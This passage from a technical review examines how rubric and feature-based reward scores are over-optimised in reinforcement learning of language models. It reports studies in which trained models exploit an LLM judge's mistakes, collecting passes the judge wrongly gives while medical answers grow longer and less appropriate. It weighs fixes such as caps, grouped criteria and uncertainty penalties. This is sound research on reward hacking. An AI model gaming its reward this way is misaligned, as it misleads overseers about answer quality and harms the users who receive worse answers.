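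In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat each criterion as an exam question with its own difficulty, and estimate an answer's quality from the pattern of passes and fails. They prove that passing one more criterion always raises the score, by an amount that depends on the other verdicts. This holds even if the judge gave the pass by mistake. Training a small model with this score raised the share of criteria passed by 1.7 percentage points compared with training on a weighted sum, but that share can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

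### Caps and required criteria

A developer can flatten a curve where further increases probably reflect error more than quality. The model stays monotone because the definition allows ties. In the table's example, capping scores at 3.7 and choosing at random among ties lowers the average true rating of the best of 16 from 3.62 to 3.52. If one of the 16 answers has an enormous undeserved score, the cap also lowers the chance of picking it from nearly 100% to 36%. The cap limits how much an answer can gain from an error, but errors below the cap still raise its score, and the capped score can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

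Making some criteria required stops an output from compensating for a serious failure with easy points elsewhere. A lattice can do this gradually. In the earlier example with ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 4, clarity adds nothing to a wrong answer. *Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution* (2026) uses a stricter rule, also monotone, that sets the total score to zero if the answer fails any criterion designed to prevent exploitation.

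The judge's mistakes matter more when criteria are required. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these mistakes are independent, it will fail a perfect answer on at least one of ten required criteria 26% of the time. Training also becomes harder when most answers fail, because the model can't learn from a group of answers that all receive the same score. And the judge can still mistakenly pass an answer that doesn't meet a required criterion.

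Other methods are designed to make the features harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with code instead of a language model where possible. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step so that the system can't rely on a fixed set of easy ones. Within a step, it uses the same shortened list for every answer to a prompt.

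### A short list of features under selection

Go and colleagues tested in 2023 whether a model with named features resists selection better than a neural preference model. They let an existing neural model, trained on more data, stand in for people and label the training comparisons. They fitted both kinds of model to these labels, used each to pick the best of n answers, and checked whether the stand-in's average score kept rising with the fitted model's as n grew. The table shows the rank correlation between the two averages:

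| Fitted model | Most candidates tested | Assistant conversations | Online forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Features scored by Flan-T5 | 256 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Neural preference model | 256 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The figures for GPT-3.5 aren't comparable with the others, because over-optimisation may appear only with more candidates. The two Flan-T5 models are a fairer comparison, and the feature-based one did much better. The gap between its scores and the stand-in's still widened as n grew, so the short list of features reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it.

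In another experiment, Go and colleagues fitted each kind of model twice, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, and used one copy to choose the answers. The two feature-based copies gave the chosen answers similar scores, even with 256 candidates, while the two neural copies disagreed more as the number of candidates grew. The feature-based model has only 14 weights to estimate, so about 500 comparisons were enough for stable agreement. But both feature-based copies used the same language model to measure the features, so they could agree even if that model's scores were wrong. The system that wrote the candidates also wasn't trained on the scores, which makes this an easier test than reinforcement learning.

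### Training against the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Its reward was the weighted share of prompt-specific criteria that an LLM judge marked as met. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that this judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that three stronger judges all rejected.

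With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The high starting level doesn't prove exploitation, because random errors by the judge also turn fails into passes. Part of the rise would also occur without exploitation once real improvements ran out, because errors would then make up more of the new passes. The rewards are stronger evidence of exploitation, since GPT-4o mini's reward kept rising while the reward based on the stronger judges levelled off.

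Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. In medicine, the three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers in 85.8% of cases when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers in 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this encouraged long answers with more errors.

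### Changing only how the criteria are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a different explanation, that a weighted sum lets easy criteria compensate for a missed critical one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions that each had a checklist of around 30 criteria. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The researchers measured coverage with criteria written for each question, like those used in training. They measured appropriateness with separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

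In training with a weighted sum of passed criteria, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and the answers became almost four times as long. The weighted sum is monotone, so monotonicity did not prevent the fall in appropriateness. In a repeat of the training, most of the damage occurred in the first 50 of 300 steps.

Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, also assessed the answers against the doctors' criteria. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the answer and DeepSeek failed it on 27.5% of these criteria. After training, the share was between 44% and 46% in three runs. This suggests that training favoured answers that Doubao judges overrate. DeepSeek makes mistakes too, although it agreed with doctors almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Appropriateness fell by 8 points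 on Doubao-lite's scores instead of 28, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed the reward:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
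| Weighted sum, one added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups and the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the weighted sum contributed to the problem. Adding one criterion to the weighted sum helped nearly as much, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics were incomplete. But the added criterion requires almost the same thing as the doctors' criteria, so that gain comes partly from training on what the test measures.

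Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as using the rewritten groups, but it provides no readable formula and no guarantee that passing another criterion won't lower the score. The groups provide that guarantee only if the judge follows its instructions, because the judge decides whether all the criteria in each group hold.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to its original level. With the weighted sum, a strong penalty for moving away from the original model's answers kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4. Training the model to imitate a public set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on both measures, with appropriateness at 66.3 and coverage about equal to that of the rewritten groups. This could be due to the mild selection or to the quality of those answers. The imitating model also got worse at two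 sets of exam questions.

The effect also depends on the task. Training with a weighted sum lowered the score on four general criteria for appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

Developers can find some of these incentives before training by editing answers and checking how the reward changes, as in the earlier test of what each feature measures. In 300 medical cases, adding a relevant item without any analysis raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the drop from deleting the key advice was too small to distinguish from noise.

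### Penalising uncertainty

If selection favours outputs whose scores are least reliable, an evaluator can subtract something for uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for doing so. When the uncertainty about a score follows a normal distribution, the rule is

adjusted score = mean − variance / (2β)

β is set to the strength of the training penalty for moving away from the original model. A smaller β makes the adjustment more cautious.

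Suppose eight of ten scoring models give an answer 4 and the other two give it 1. The mean is 3.4 and the variance is 1.6, so with β = 1 the adjusted score is 2.6. A second answer that all ten models score 3 stays at 3, so the adjustment ranks it above the first. With β = 0.25, the first answer's adjusted score would be 0.2, lower than any of the ten scores, because these scores don't follow a normal distribution. For the same β, the general formula, −β × log(average of exp(−score/β)), gives 1.4. Its result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest single score as β approaches zero.

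The adjustment needs an accurate variance, but an estimate from five models is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they cite studies from 2024 in which such penalties reduced over-optimisation of neural reward models. One of those studies noted that the models can share errors. Newer proposals define uncertainty differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features lie far from those of answers produced before reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also counts uncertainty about people's preferences, which could penalise a good answer because tastes differ. No published study appears to have tested an uncertainty penalty on a scoring model with a short list of named features.

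For such a model, the penalty should help with unusual combinations of features but not with a judge's repeated mistakes. If ten scoring models all use the same correctness score, they will agree about a wrong answer that the judge overrates. The answer may even have ordinary scores of 5 for correctness and 5 for clarity, and the data may contain hundreds of similar cases. Detecting the mistake requires a different judge or a person.

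A variance penalty can also break monotonicity. Suppose an answer has a predicted rating of 4.0 with a variance of 0.2. A better correctness score would raise the predicted rating to 4.3, but it would also raise the variance to 1.0 because the data contain few such answers. With β = 1, which subtracts half the variance, the adjusted score falls from 3.9 to 3.8.

One cautious score that avoids this is the lower limit set by monotonicity, which is the highest fitted rating among rated combinations that are no better on any feature. Raising a feature never lowers this limit, because it can only add combinations to the comparison. The limit also stops rising beyond the best rated combinations, which removes the reward for pushing features further. But with nine features, many outputs have few or no rated combinations below them, so good answers with an unusual mix of strengths would score near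 the bottom of the scale.
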